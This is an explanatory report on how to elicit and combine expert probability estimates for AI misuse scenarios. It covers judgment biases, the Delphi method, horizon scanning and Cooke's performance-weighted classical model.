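Changing the question can remove most of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second group of men is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it a higher percentage. The researchers tried the following changes with new groups of students:

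| Version of the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Original, in percentages | 65% |
| Students first estimate the percentage of men over 55 | 31% |
| Students estimate how many of 100 men, not a percentage | 25% |
| Both changes | 11% |

An organiser could ask experts how many of 100 hospitals would suffer a given attack in a year, and have them estimate each condition separately before estimating the combination. Asking this way is harder for a one-off catastrophe because there aren't 100 cases to picture.

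Critics of this research argue that some of the errors are misunderstandings. Their main example is Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, which describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Gigerenzer (1991) disputed that such answers reveal faulty reasoning. He argues that many biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies (recounted in Collins, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*). He and Ralph Hertwig later added that people may take "probable" to mean "plausible" or "believable", and a feminist bank teller is a more believable answer about Linda. Derbyshire's warning about scenario workshops concerned the reverse confusion, in which people take "plausible" to mean "probable".

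This explanation fits the Linda problem better than it fits the forecasts made in Istanbul. The forecasters picked percentages from a scale, which leaves less room to read "probability" as "believability". Each of them also saw only one version, so they had no reason to think that a break in relations meant a break without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman also found the error in bets on rolls of a die, where the question didn't mention probability. In 2001, Hertwig and Kahneman published joint experiments on the Linda problem, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and found that people still made the error with some wordings of the frequency question. The dispute matters little to an organiser, because both sides have evidence that frequency questions reduce the error.

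### Imagining an event

People tend to think an event more likely once they have imagined it, even without any added detail. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Students who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than students who imagined a Ford victory did. Earlier researchers had found that explaining an event makes it seem more likely, and attributed this to the causal links people come up with. Carroll thought that making the event easier to imagine could be enough.

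Imagining an event can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who only read about them. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining them made the disease seem less likely. People who act out attacks may therefore overestimate the likelihood of those that are easy to picture, such as a phone scam, and underestimate those that are harder to picture, such as the slow corruption of a database.

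The best-tested remedy is to have people explain how things could turn out differently. In experiments that Edward Hirt and Keith Markman published in 1995, people who explained a second possible outcome were less biased toward the one they had explained first. An organiser could ask everyone who writes a misuse scenario to describe how the attempt would most likely fail before collecting probabilities.

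### What people don't miss

The errors so far concern events that somebody has described, but Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied omitted events in a 1978 experiment, which Slovic and colleagues describe in their later paper. The experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. The tree showed why a car might not start. It had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

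Some students saw a pruned tree of reasons a car might not start, without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students with the full tree had attributed 47% of failures to those three branches and "other" combined, so "other" should have received 47% in the pruned tree, but it received 14%. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A third group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches and gave "other" 23% when it should have received 61%. In a second study, people with a pruned tree also thought that starting failures were less likely overall. A short list of threats could similarly make misuse as a whole seem less likely.

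Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did only somewhat better than the students. They gave "other" 22% when it should have received 44%, or about half the correct share, while the students gave it about a third of the correct share. The groups were small, with 16 mechanics and fewer than 30 students for each pruned tree, but the gaps are large. Specialists who know a threat well may still not notice when a list omits it.

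The number of categories may be part of the explanation. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people who divide probability among listed events lean toward giving each an equal share. They suggest that people start from an even split and adjust it too little. "Other" would then start at 25% in a list with three named threats and at 5% in a list with 19, even if the longer list only divided the same three threats more finely.

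An even split can't explain the whole fault-tree result. The three deleted branches and "other" were four of the seven categories in the full tree, so an even split would have given them 57%. In a pruned tree, "other" was one of four categories and would have received 25%, a fall of 32 percentage points. The students' estimates fell by 33 and 38 points even though they were nowhere near evenly split, so the students probably also forgot causes that the diagram didn't show.

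### Unpacking "other attacks"

If people underrate the possibilities a list leaves out, the obvious remedy is to name some of them. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) measured the effect of doing this with 59 hospital doctors, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half had a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave a total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

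Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, had proposed an explanation. In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

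If A consists of two separate parts, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and draws their attention to the ones they remembered, so the parts usually have more support than the whole.

Suppose an organiser asks a developer's staff what form the next serious AI-assisted attack on a hospital will take. With made-up numbers, fraud has a support of 5, ransomware 3 and "other attacks" 2. Dividing each by the total of 10 gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The organiser then splits "other attacks" into blackmail of staff, sabotage by an insider, forged medical orders and "anything else". If each of the four has a support of 1, the total for "other attacks" doubles to 4 and its probability rises to 33%, even though the staff have no new information about hospitals.

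| Category | "Other attacks" left whole | "Other attacks" split | "Other attacks" and fraud both split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50% | 42% | 53% |
| Ransomware | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Other attacks | 20% | 33% | 27% |

In the last column, the organiser has also split fraud into several kinds, which raises its support from 5 to 8. Fraud now has a higher probability than at the start, and ransomware has lost a third of its share only because nobody split it. An organiser who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing which categories to split. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore advise doctors to unpack broad categories and to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail.

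Estimates from separate teams can go wrong in the same way. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 doctors how long a heart-attack patient would live, with each doctor estimating the probability of only one of four possible outcomes. The four average estimates should have added up to 100% but came to 164%. By contrast, when some medical students estimated the probability that the patient would survive his hospital stay and others the probability that he would die during it, the averages added up to 99%. The doctors were therefore discounting alternatives that nobody had spelled out, not simply inflating whatever they were asked about. If a developer's fraud, cybersecurity and biology teams each estimate how likely their own threat is to cause the next major incident, somebody should check whether the numbers add up to more than 100%.

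Naming examples of a category doesn't always make people judge it more probable. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that typical examples made no difference and atypical ones lowered the judged probability. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from a disease, perhaps because they thought of the examples instead of cancer and heart disease. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which added detail often made an event seem less likely, particularly when people would have thought of the details anyway. They attribute this to the longer description being harder to process.

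These results are a problem for anyone looking for novel misuse, since novel examples are often atypical. An organiser who asks for one probability for "forged medical orders or any other attack" may get a lower number than for "any attack". Asking for a separate estimate for each part and adding them up, as the doctors did with their diagnoses, is safer because the common threats still get their own estimates. If the organiser needs a single question with examples, the examples should be varied. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports four experiments with 1,115 participants, in which people gave a category a higher probability when the examples differed from each other. For instance, they judged an Italian businessman likelier to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest,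 Prague or some other European city".

### Why the errors pull in opposite directions

A scenario with an actor, a motive and a sequence of steps gives people something to picture and a reason to believe it, which a catch-all category like "other attacks" does not. When probabilities must add up to 100%, overrating the detailed scenario also means underrating the catch-all, as when people assigned the battery part of the deleted branches' share.

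People can underestimate a type of misuse and later overestimate it. They give it almost no weight while it is still an unidentified part of "other attacks", but may give it too much once somebody has written it up as a good story. A sharp rise in its estimated probability at that point is therefore poor evidence that the developer has found a major threat.

The remedies can also work against each other. Naming more possibilities reminds people of what they had left out, but each new description is another story that they may find too convincing. Reducing every scenario to a bare label avoids that problem, but people then overlook possibilities again. A reasonable compromise is to describe every class briefly and at the same length, and to keep the full stories for the people who test the model. An organiser can also give half of the experts a list with "other attacks" as a single category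 and the other half a list that splits it into several. If the two groups give estimates of 20% and 33%, the final estimate should be a range at least that wide.

### Evaluators and novelty

The people who choose which scenarios to pursue may also be biased against novel ones. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl had 142 researchers each score 15 randomly assigned medical research proposals. They measured a proposal's novelty by whether earlier publications had combined the same topics. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field.

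The evidence that evaluators are harsher on proposals in their own field is stronger than the evidence that they penalize novelty. Evaluators were randomly assigned, so specialists from near and distant fields scored the same proposals. Novelty can't be separated from the proposal in this way, so some novel proposals may have deserved their low scores. Harshness can also be useful in judging threats, since a virologist will notice an impossible step that a lawyer would miss. But a developer who lets only virologists screen biological scenarios will probably reject some good ones.

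Laypeople may be more open to unusual ideas than experts are. Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda (2016) compared crowdfunding decisions about theatre projects with experts' judgments. The two groups mostly agreed, and where they disagreed, the crowd was usually the one that wanted to fund the project. The projects that only the crowd liked did about as well as those both groups liked.

People who produce ideas themselves may be even better judges. Justin Berg (2016) had circus professionals predict how much audiences would like new acts. Performers and other creators judged their colleagues' novel acts more accurately than managers did, but were no better than managers at judging their own. This suggests letting contributors score each other's misuse scenarios while a specialist checks the individual steps. Berg could compare the predictions with real audiences' reactions, whereas a developer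 may wait years to learn whether a rejected scenario was good.

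## How does the Delphi method work, and what happens to minority views?

Experts who judge the same scenario separately often disagree, and an organiser has to turn their answers into something a developer can use. The usual solution is a meeting, but Dalkey noted in *The Delphi Method* (1969) that the person who talks most has a large influence on the group's opinion, and that how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Delphi replaces the meeting with a series of anonymous questionnaires. This reliably brings the experts' answers closer together, but it is less certain to bring them closer to the truth. That uncertainty matters most when one expert has seen a danger that the others missed.

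Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave its aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. They first applied it to a threat that had never materialised, asking four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and the final ones from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the true number lay in the final range, so the study showed only that the procedure produces agreement.

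### A study from start to finish

Delphi designs vary widely. *The Delphi Method*, a handbook edited by Linstone and Turoff (1975), defines Delphi loosely as a way of structuring a group's communication. A study of AI misuse might go as follows.

The organiser first recruits a panel. Larger panels are generally more accurate, and in Dalkey's data the error was still falling at 29 members, the largest group he had. Reputation is a poor guide to whom to invite, because in many fields experience and standing don't predict how accurately people estimate (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*). When Hemming and colleagues asked participants in a study of the Great Barrier Reef to name experts, the participants named 85 men and 37 women.

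In an open first round, panellists write down the kinds of misuse they expect. The facilitator merges duplicates and turns the list into a questionnaire. A scenario that only one person proposed goes on the list like any other, unless the facilitator mistakes it for a variant of a familiar one. Letting proposers check the merged list would catch most of these mistakes.

The panellists then estimate the probability of each scenario class, separately and anonymously. The facilitator sends everyone the median and the quartiles, the two values that enclose the middle half of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which panellists whose answers lie outside that range must defend or reconsider them. The facilitator circulates the arguments without names, and everyone answers again.

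Some organisers fix the number of rounds in advance, and others stop when the answers have converged. One chapter of Linstone and Turoff's handbook proposes a better rule, which is to stop when the answers no longer change. If two camps have heard each other's arguments and still disagree, that disagreement is also a result. Three rounds typically take three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which tried using language models as panellists partly for this reason.

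### Accuracy

RAND tested the method on questions with known answers. Dalkey had students estimate facts from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Their answers to a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000. They then saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again. Of 220 group medians, 89 moved closer to the truth, 51 moved further away and 80 stayed the same. He also compared questionnaires with structured discussion in two groups of five. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 of 20 questions, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

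*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments published up to then. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups five times and worse once, with two ties. They had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having some structure.

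In an earlier, less favourable review, published in 1991, Fred Woudenberg found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of obtaining judgments, and concluded that Delphi's consensus came mainly from pressure to conform. The two reviews are easier to reconcile if Delphi's gains are usually small, because a count of wins gives a slight improvement the same weight as a large one. Dalkey described the improvement in his own experiments as small.

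It's also unclear how far any of this applies to expert panels. Rowe and Wright warn that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs in important ways from the original concept. Students guessing almanac facts have few arguments to exchange, whereas a fraud investigator and a security engineer may each know things that would change the other's mind. Sackman (1974) argued in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique RAND itself published, that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had shown it to be scientifically tenable, but few methods of judging unprecedented misuse would meet that standard.

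### Persuasion and conformity

Panellists may change an estimate because they have learned something, or because they see that it differs from the rest of the group's. Dalkey could partly separate these influences because he knew the right answers. The further people were from the median, the more they changed their answers. Distance from the truth also had an effect, but the "pull of the median" was much stronger.

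Conformity can still improve a group's answer. The students who kept their first estimates tended to be near the median and were more accurate than those who changed, so convergence moved poor guesses toward better ones. This is desirable when people at the extremes know less, as is likely for a question about telephones in Africa. But on a misuse panel, the expert furthest from the median may be the only one who knows how the attack would work, and would feel the same pressure to conform.

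Agreement is also a worse sign of accuracy after feedback than before it. In the first round, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of the answers, so groups that agreed were usually closer to the truth. By the second round, the spread had shrunk more than the error, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. If everybody moved to the median, they would agree completely, but the median would be exactly as wrong as before. An organiser should therefore publish the spread from the first round, since the final spread makes the panel look more certain than is justified.

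The evidence is mixed on whether exchanging reasons improves accuracy. In one of Dalkey's experiments, people whose answers fell outside the middle half wrote down their reasons, and circulating these didn't make the group more accurate. In an experiment published in 1996, Gene Rowe and George Wright gave some forecasters the other panellists' reasons and others only the median. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. An organiser could therefore circulate reasons and hold back the median. Dalkey suggested a milder change, telling each person only their own percentile, so that they have no number to move toward.

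Helmer's rule requires panellists with unusual answers to defend them, which gives the minority extra work. A panellist who says 20% has to write a justification that a colleague who says 0.2% does not, and can avoid it by moving to the middle. Asking everyone for reasons removes this incentive to conform. On misuse panels, a biosecurity specialist may also know why an attack is easier than it looks and rightly refuse to write it down. The other panellists then see a high estimate with no argument for it and have little reason to change their own.

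### One expert against eight

Suppose nine experts estimate the probability that a scenario class will cause a major incident within a year, and their answers, in percent, are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 20. The median is the fifth answer, 0.2%. The mean, the sum divided by nine, is about 2.5%. The geometric mean, the ninth root of the product, is about 0.42%. The table shows how each changes with the ninth expert's answer.

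| Ninth expert's estimate | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.30% | 0.42% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.42% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.50% | 10.3% |

Without the ninth expert, the median would still be 0.2%. The geometric mean would change a little and the mean would change a lot. When the ninth expert's estimate is 90%, the mean is ten times higher than any of the other eight estimates.

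Which of them is best depends on why the experts disagree. If all nine have the same evidence and differ only because guessing is hard, the median or geometric mean is a sensible choice. Dalkey's students seem to have been in that position, and their errors were roughly symmetrical when measured as ratios, which suits both. But if the ninth expert knows of a path that the others don't, the question is how likely that expert is to be right. Suppose the chance is only 1 in 20, and the true probability is 20% if the expert is right and 0.2% otherwise. The overall probability is then

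0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.2% ≈ 1.2%

This is six times the median, and it comes from an expert who is probably wrong. For a tail scenario, a factor of six could determine whether a developer tests for it.

No formula for combining estimates can recover an opinion that an expert has already given up. If one of nine experts drops from 20% to 2% in the second round to be closer to the group, the mean falls from 2.5% to 0.5%. The developer needs to see the first-round estimates, and would benefit from asking anyone with a very high estimate to explain it privately before averaging them.

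### Designs that keep disagreement

The mean gives a careless mistake as much weight as a rare insight. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified Delphi, addresses this weakness by letting people discuss their estimates without having to agree. Hemming and colleagues tested it with 76 participants, who predicted 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish.

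Participants began by investigating each topic alone and answering four questions. What is the lowest plausible value? What is the highest? What is your best estimate? How confident are you, in percent, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values? Earlier research had found that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level. To make the ranges comparable, the researchers then rescaled them all to 80% confidence. With a best estimate B, a lower bound L and a confidence of C percent, the new lower bound is

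L₈₀ = B − (B − L) × 80 / C

and the upper bound works the same way. An expert who expects 10 incidents a year, with a range of 4 to 22 and 60% confidence, gets a range of 2 to 26.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into eight groups. Members of each group saw one another's anonymous estimates and discussed them by email for ten days. The facilitator asked people with the highest and lowest estimates to explain them. One participant had predicted 60 starfish per two-minute survey, noticed the mistake and corrected it to 0.6. Another had mistaken the reef's location and lowered their estimate to 4. The survey later found 0.14. In a group of ten whose other members averaged 1, the uncorrected 60 would have raised the mean to 6.9.

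Participants then gave a second private estimate, and the researchers took the mean for each group. Group means almost always did better than individuals, and the discussion improved both. Hemming and colleagues also warn against assuming that group members should end up agreeing. However, 18 of the 76 participants dropped out before the second round. If people with unusual views are more likely to leave, the final average loses those views, just as a median would. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adopted IDEA for AI risks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

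Other Delphi designs treat disagreement as the main result. *The Delphi Technique* describes Murray Turoff's policy Delphi, which seeks the "strongest possible opposing viewpoints" on an issue instead of consensus. Panellists rate proposals on separate scales, including desirability and feasibility, so the organiser can see what they disagree about. In 2003 the Finnish researcher Petri Tapio proposed sorting the final answers into clusters and writing a scenario for each. A developer who applied his approach to the nine estimates above would get two scenarios, one in which the attack is very unlikely and one in which it is a serious prospect, with the reasons for each.

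### Horizon scanning

Horizon scans use a similar procedure to look for new issues. A panel of specialists submits issues, scores them, discusses the best and scores them again. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* defines horizon scanning as a systematic search for potentially significant threats and opportunities that a field does not yet recognise well. It cites the introduction of biofuels in North America and Europe as the kind of surprise that scanning might prevent. The aim of horizon scanning is close to what OpenAI asked of the public in its Preparedness Challenge.

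For *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025) looked for issues that were "novel, plausible and high-impact" in the military use of AI to enhance human performance. Their 33 participants proposed 62 issues and scored each from 0 to 1,000. The organisers sent the 12 highest-scoring issues back to the participants and assigned each issue at least two "cynics" who had not proposed it. The cynics researched the issue in depth before a two-day workshop in Boston. They were a check on weak ideas that had scored well, but nobody was assigned to defend good ideas outside the top 12.

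The organisers could drop a minority view before anyone discussed it. They converted each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below that participant's own average, and ranked the issues by their mean z-score. They chose this measure partly to limit the influence of outliers. If one participant rates an issue three standard deviations above their average and the other 32 rate it 0.2 below theirs, its mean is −0.1, and it has little chance of making the top 12. The single score also combined novelty, plausibility and impact, so a low score could mean that an issue was far-fetched or already well known. Scoring the three separately, and reserving a few places for issues that one participant rates very highly, would address both problems.

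Conservation scientists have gone back to see how one scan turned out. The first global conservation scan, published in 2009, listed 15 issues. It was meant to draw attention to speculative or little-known issues, according to the British Ecological Society's *Horizon Scanning Reveals Issues of Conservation Concern for 2010*, and did not rank them. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, traced each issue through the scientific literature and the news:

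| Outcome after ten years | Issues |
|---|---|
| Widespread attention and effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

Microplastic pollution and synthetic meat were among the five issues with widespread effects. Eleven of the 15 issues had at least moderate effects, an impressive share for topics the panel had chosen because few people knew about them. But with only 15 issues, the result is consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. William Sutherland led both the scan and the review. News coverage measures attention as well as impact, and the scan may have created some of that attention.

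A high success rate isn't necessarily the right goal either. A panel can raise its rate by choosing issues that are more likely to occur, and a developer looking for tail scenarios should expect most of them never to happen.

The review followed the 15 issues on the list, so it is also much better evidence about what the panel chose than about what it missed. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the panel for a South African scan named the risk of diseases spreading from animals to people but did not consider how a pandemic would affect conservation, a partial miss that *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* acknowledges. AI developers could similarly list the right capability but overlook the harm it leads to.

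Comparing the issues a panel rejects with those it chooses would help test its scoring. For *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025* (2024), the panel chose 15 issues from 96. If the other 81 matter as often as the chosen 15 over the next decade, the scoring will not have helped the panel pick out important issues. A developer could run the same test on misuse scenarios by keeping every one its reviewers reject, with the scores and the name of anyone who objected, and checking the list against recorded incidents each year.

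## Does weighting experts by past performance give better estimates?

In the earlier example of nine experts, one expert's estimate of 20% raised the mean from 0.35% to about 2.5%. If that expert had half the total weight, the mean would be about 10%. Performance weighting uses seed questions to set each expert's weight, because reputation is a poor guide to accuracy.

The best-known method of weighting experts by past performance is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. On new questions, its weights have usually produced much narrower but somewhat less accurate ranges than equal weighting. Whether that counts as better depends on how the model scores experts.

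### The calibration score

Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each unknown quantity, in both seed and target questions. For example, an expert asked how many hospitals will report a ransomware attack next year might answer 20, 50 and 120. This means the expert sees a 5% chance that the number is below 20, an even chance that it is below 50, and a 5% chance that it is above 120.

The model is meant for quantities like this one, not for yes-or-no events. Cooke also proposed a version for events, but *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) reports that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more seed questions. An organiser would therefore do better to ask how many incidents of some type will occur than whether one will occur.

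The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, the true values fall into these intervals, in the long run, in the proportions

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analyst counts how many of the M true answers fell into each interval and divides by M to get the observed proportions s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The gap between s and p is

D = Σ sₗ · ln(sₗ / pₗ)

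where intervals without any hits add nothing. D is zero if the proportions match exactly and grows as they diverge. For a perfectly calibrated expert, 2M · D approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how large such gaps become by chance. The calibration score is

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2M · D)

This is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke and his colleagues now call it "statistical accuracy".

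Take an expert, A, who answers ten seed questions. One true value lies below A's 5th percentile, four lie between the 5th and the 50th, four between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. Then

D = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.45) ≈ 0.044

so 2M · D is about 0.89 and C is 0.83. No expert can score higher on ten questions, because a perfect match would need half a hit in each outer interval.

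Expert B is overconfident, with hits of (3, 2, 2, 3). Six of the ten true values fell outside B's 90% ranges, when one should have. D is 0.75, 2M · D is 15.0 and C is about 0.002, which means a perfectly calibrated expert would score this badly about once in 500 attempts.

### The information score and the weights

An expert could become well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, which would be useless. The model therefore also measures how concentrated each answer is. The analyst first sets a full range for the question, usually from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, extended by 10% at each end. If rₗ is the fraction of this range that interval l covers, the information score for one question is

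I = Σ pₗ · ln(pₗ / rₗ)

For a percentage, the full range can be 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 has r = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) and an information score of 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The score doesn't depend on the true answer. It depends on how concentrated the probability is, not just on the width of the range. In an example from Hanea and Nane, an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 scores as well as the one who answers 40, 50 and 60, despite giving a much wider range, because almost half of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

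The analyst averages the information scores over the seed questions and multiplies the average by the calibration score. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off α get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their products:

w = C · I / (sum of C · I over all experts with C ≥ α)

Suppose that A's answers are typically like 30, 50 and 70, while B's are like 40, 50 and 60. A third expert, C, gives ranges as narrow as B's but has hits of (2, 3, 3, 2). With a cut-off of 0.05, the weights are:

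| Expert | Hits | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 80% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0% |
| C | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 20% |

For a target question, the analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' probabilities at every possible value. If A, B and C think there is a 5%, 60% and 40% chance that more than 100 hospitals will report an attack, the weighted average is 12%, compared with 35% under equal weighting.

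Calibration affects the weights far more than information does, because calibration scores within a panel can differ by several orders of magnitude, while information scores usually differ by less than a factor of three. Even without a cut-off, B would get less than half a percent of the weight.

The theory behind the model requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its value. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes three ways to set it. An analyst can use a conventional threshold such as 0.05, set the cut-off low enough that every expert keeps some weight, or try every possible value and keep the one that gives the combined answer the best score. The last option is common and often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. On a misuse panel, this could remove a minority view from the combined answer or let that view determine the answer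 entirely.

### What ten seed questions can reveal

Expert C had two more misses than A, but C's calibration score is about an eighth of A's. Small differences in luck can therefore change the weights a great deal. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical 90% ranges on ten questions. The one who also got four medians exactly right scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83. The model counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it, so the four exact answers made it look as if too many true values fell below that expert's medians.

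*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) uses simulations to test which differences between experts the calibration score can detect. It compares a perfectly calibrated expert with an overconfident one whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher score 14% of the time with ten seed questions and 24% of the time with five. If that expert's ranges contain the true value 80% of the time instead, even 50 questions aren't enough to distinguish the two statistically. The method can therefore identify very poor experts but can't reliably rank good ones.

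### Performance on new questions

Analysts rarely learn the answers to their target questions, so nearly all the evidence on whether weighting improves estimates comes from seed questions, whose answers they know. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts, on subjects such as ice sheets, obesity and invasive carp. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, so there was plenty of room for weights to help.

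Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies when both were scored on the same seed questions used to set the weights. For a fairer comparison, Colson and Cooke calculated the weights from 80% of a study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. They did this for every possible 80% subset (45 subsets for a study with ten questions) and averaged the results. On the questions left out, performance weighting had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result this lopsided would be about 1 in 1,000.

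The combined score has two parts, calibration and information. Performance weighting had about three-quarters of equal weighting's calibration score but twice its information score, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 42 of them, but its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting.

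Cooke and colleagues call this loss modest, since a perfectly calibrated expert's score averages 0.5 in the long run. But most of these tests used only two or three questions, which makes the scores hard to interpret. A rough calculation, assuming that misses are equally likely on either side, suggests that 90% ranges that contain 90% of the true values would average about 0.55 on such short tests. Ranges that contain only 75% would average a little over 0.4. By this estimate, equal weighting was close to perfectly calibrated and performance weighting was noticeably overconfident.

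In the combined score, doubling the information makes up for halving the calibration score. A developer might not accept that trade-off. If the upper end of the range determines whether a tail scenario gets tested, a range that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide. But narrower ranges are more useful for choosing between two threats whose wide ranges overlap almost completely.

The benefit also depends on having at least one good expert. In Colson and Cooke's data, performance weighting's combined score was on average 54% higher than equal weighting's when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 14% higher when it wasn't.

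### The dispute over leave-one-out tests

Early tests were less favourable. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question, and how well it performs on questions not used to set the weights. The guarantee of honesty holds only for averages over a long series of questions, and ten questions are too few. To test the second point, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance.

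Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, confirmed the half of Clemen's numbers he checked, but objected to the test because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just before the analyst uses the weights to predict the answer to that question. Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 larger studies into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons, which aren't fully independent because each study contributed two.

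He later illustrated the bias with a coin. One expert says the probability of heads is 0.8, and another says 0.2. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined probability of heads is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert appears four times as credible, and the combined probability of heads becomes

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

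The removed tail then gets a probability of only 0.32. The same happens with each of the ten tosses. Since (0.32 / 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01, the weighted forecast looks about 100 times worse than it should.

The objection is sound for this case, but the case is extreme. If eight of the ten tosses had been heads, the first expert would have received almost all the weight whichever toss the analyst removed, and the test would have caused little distortion. The bias is therefore largest when experts are closely matched and there are few seed questions. Weights are also least reliable in those conditions, so some of the instability that Clemen's test detected is a real weakness of the method.

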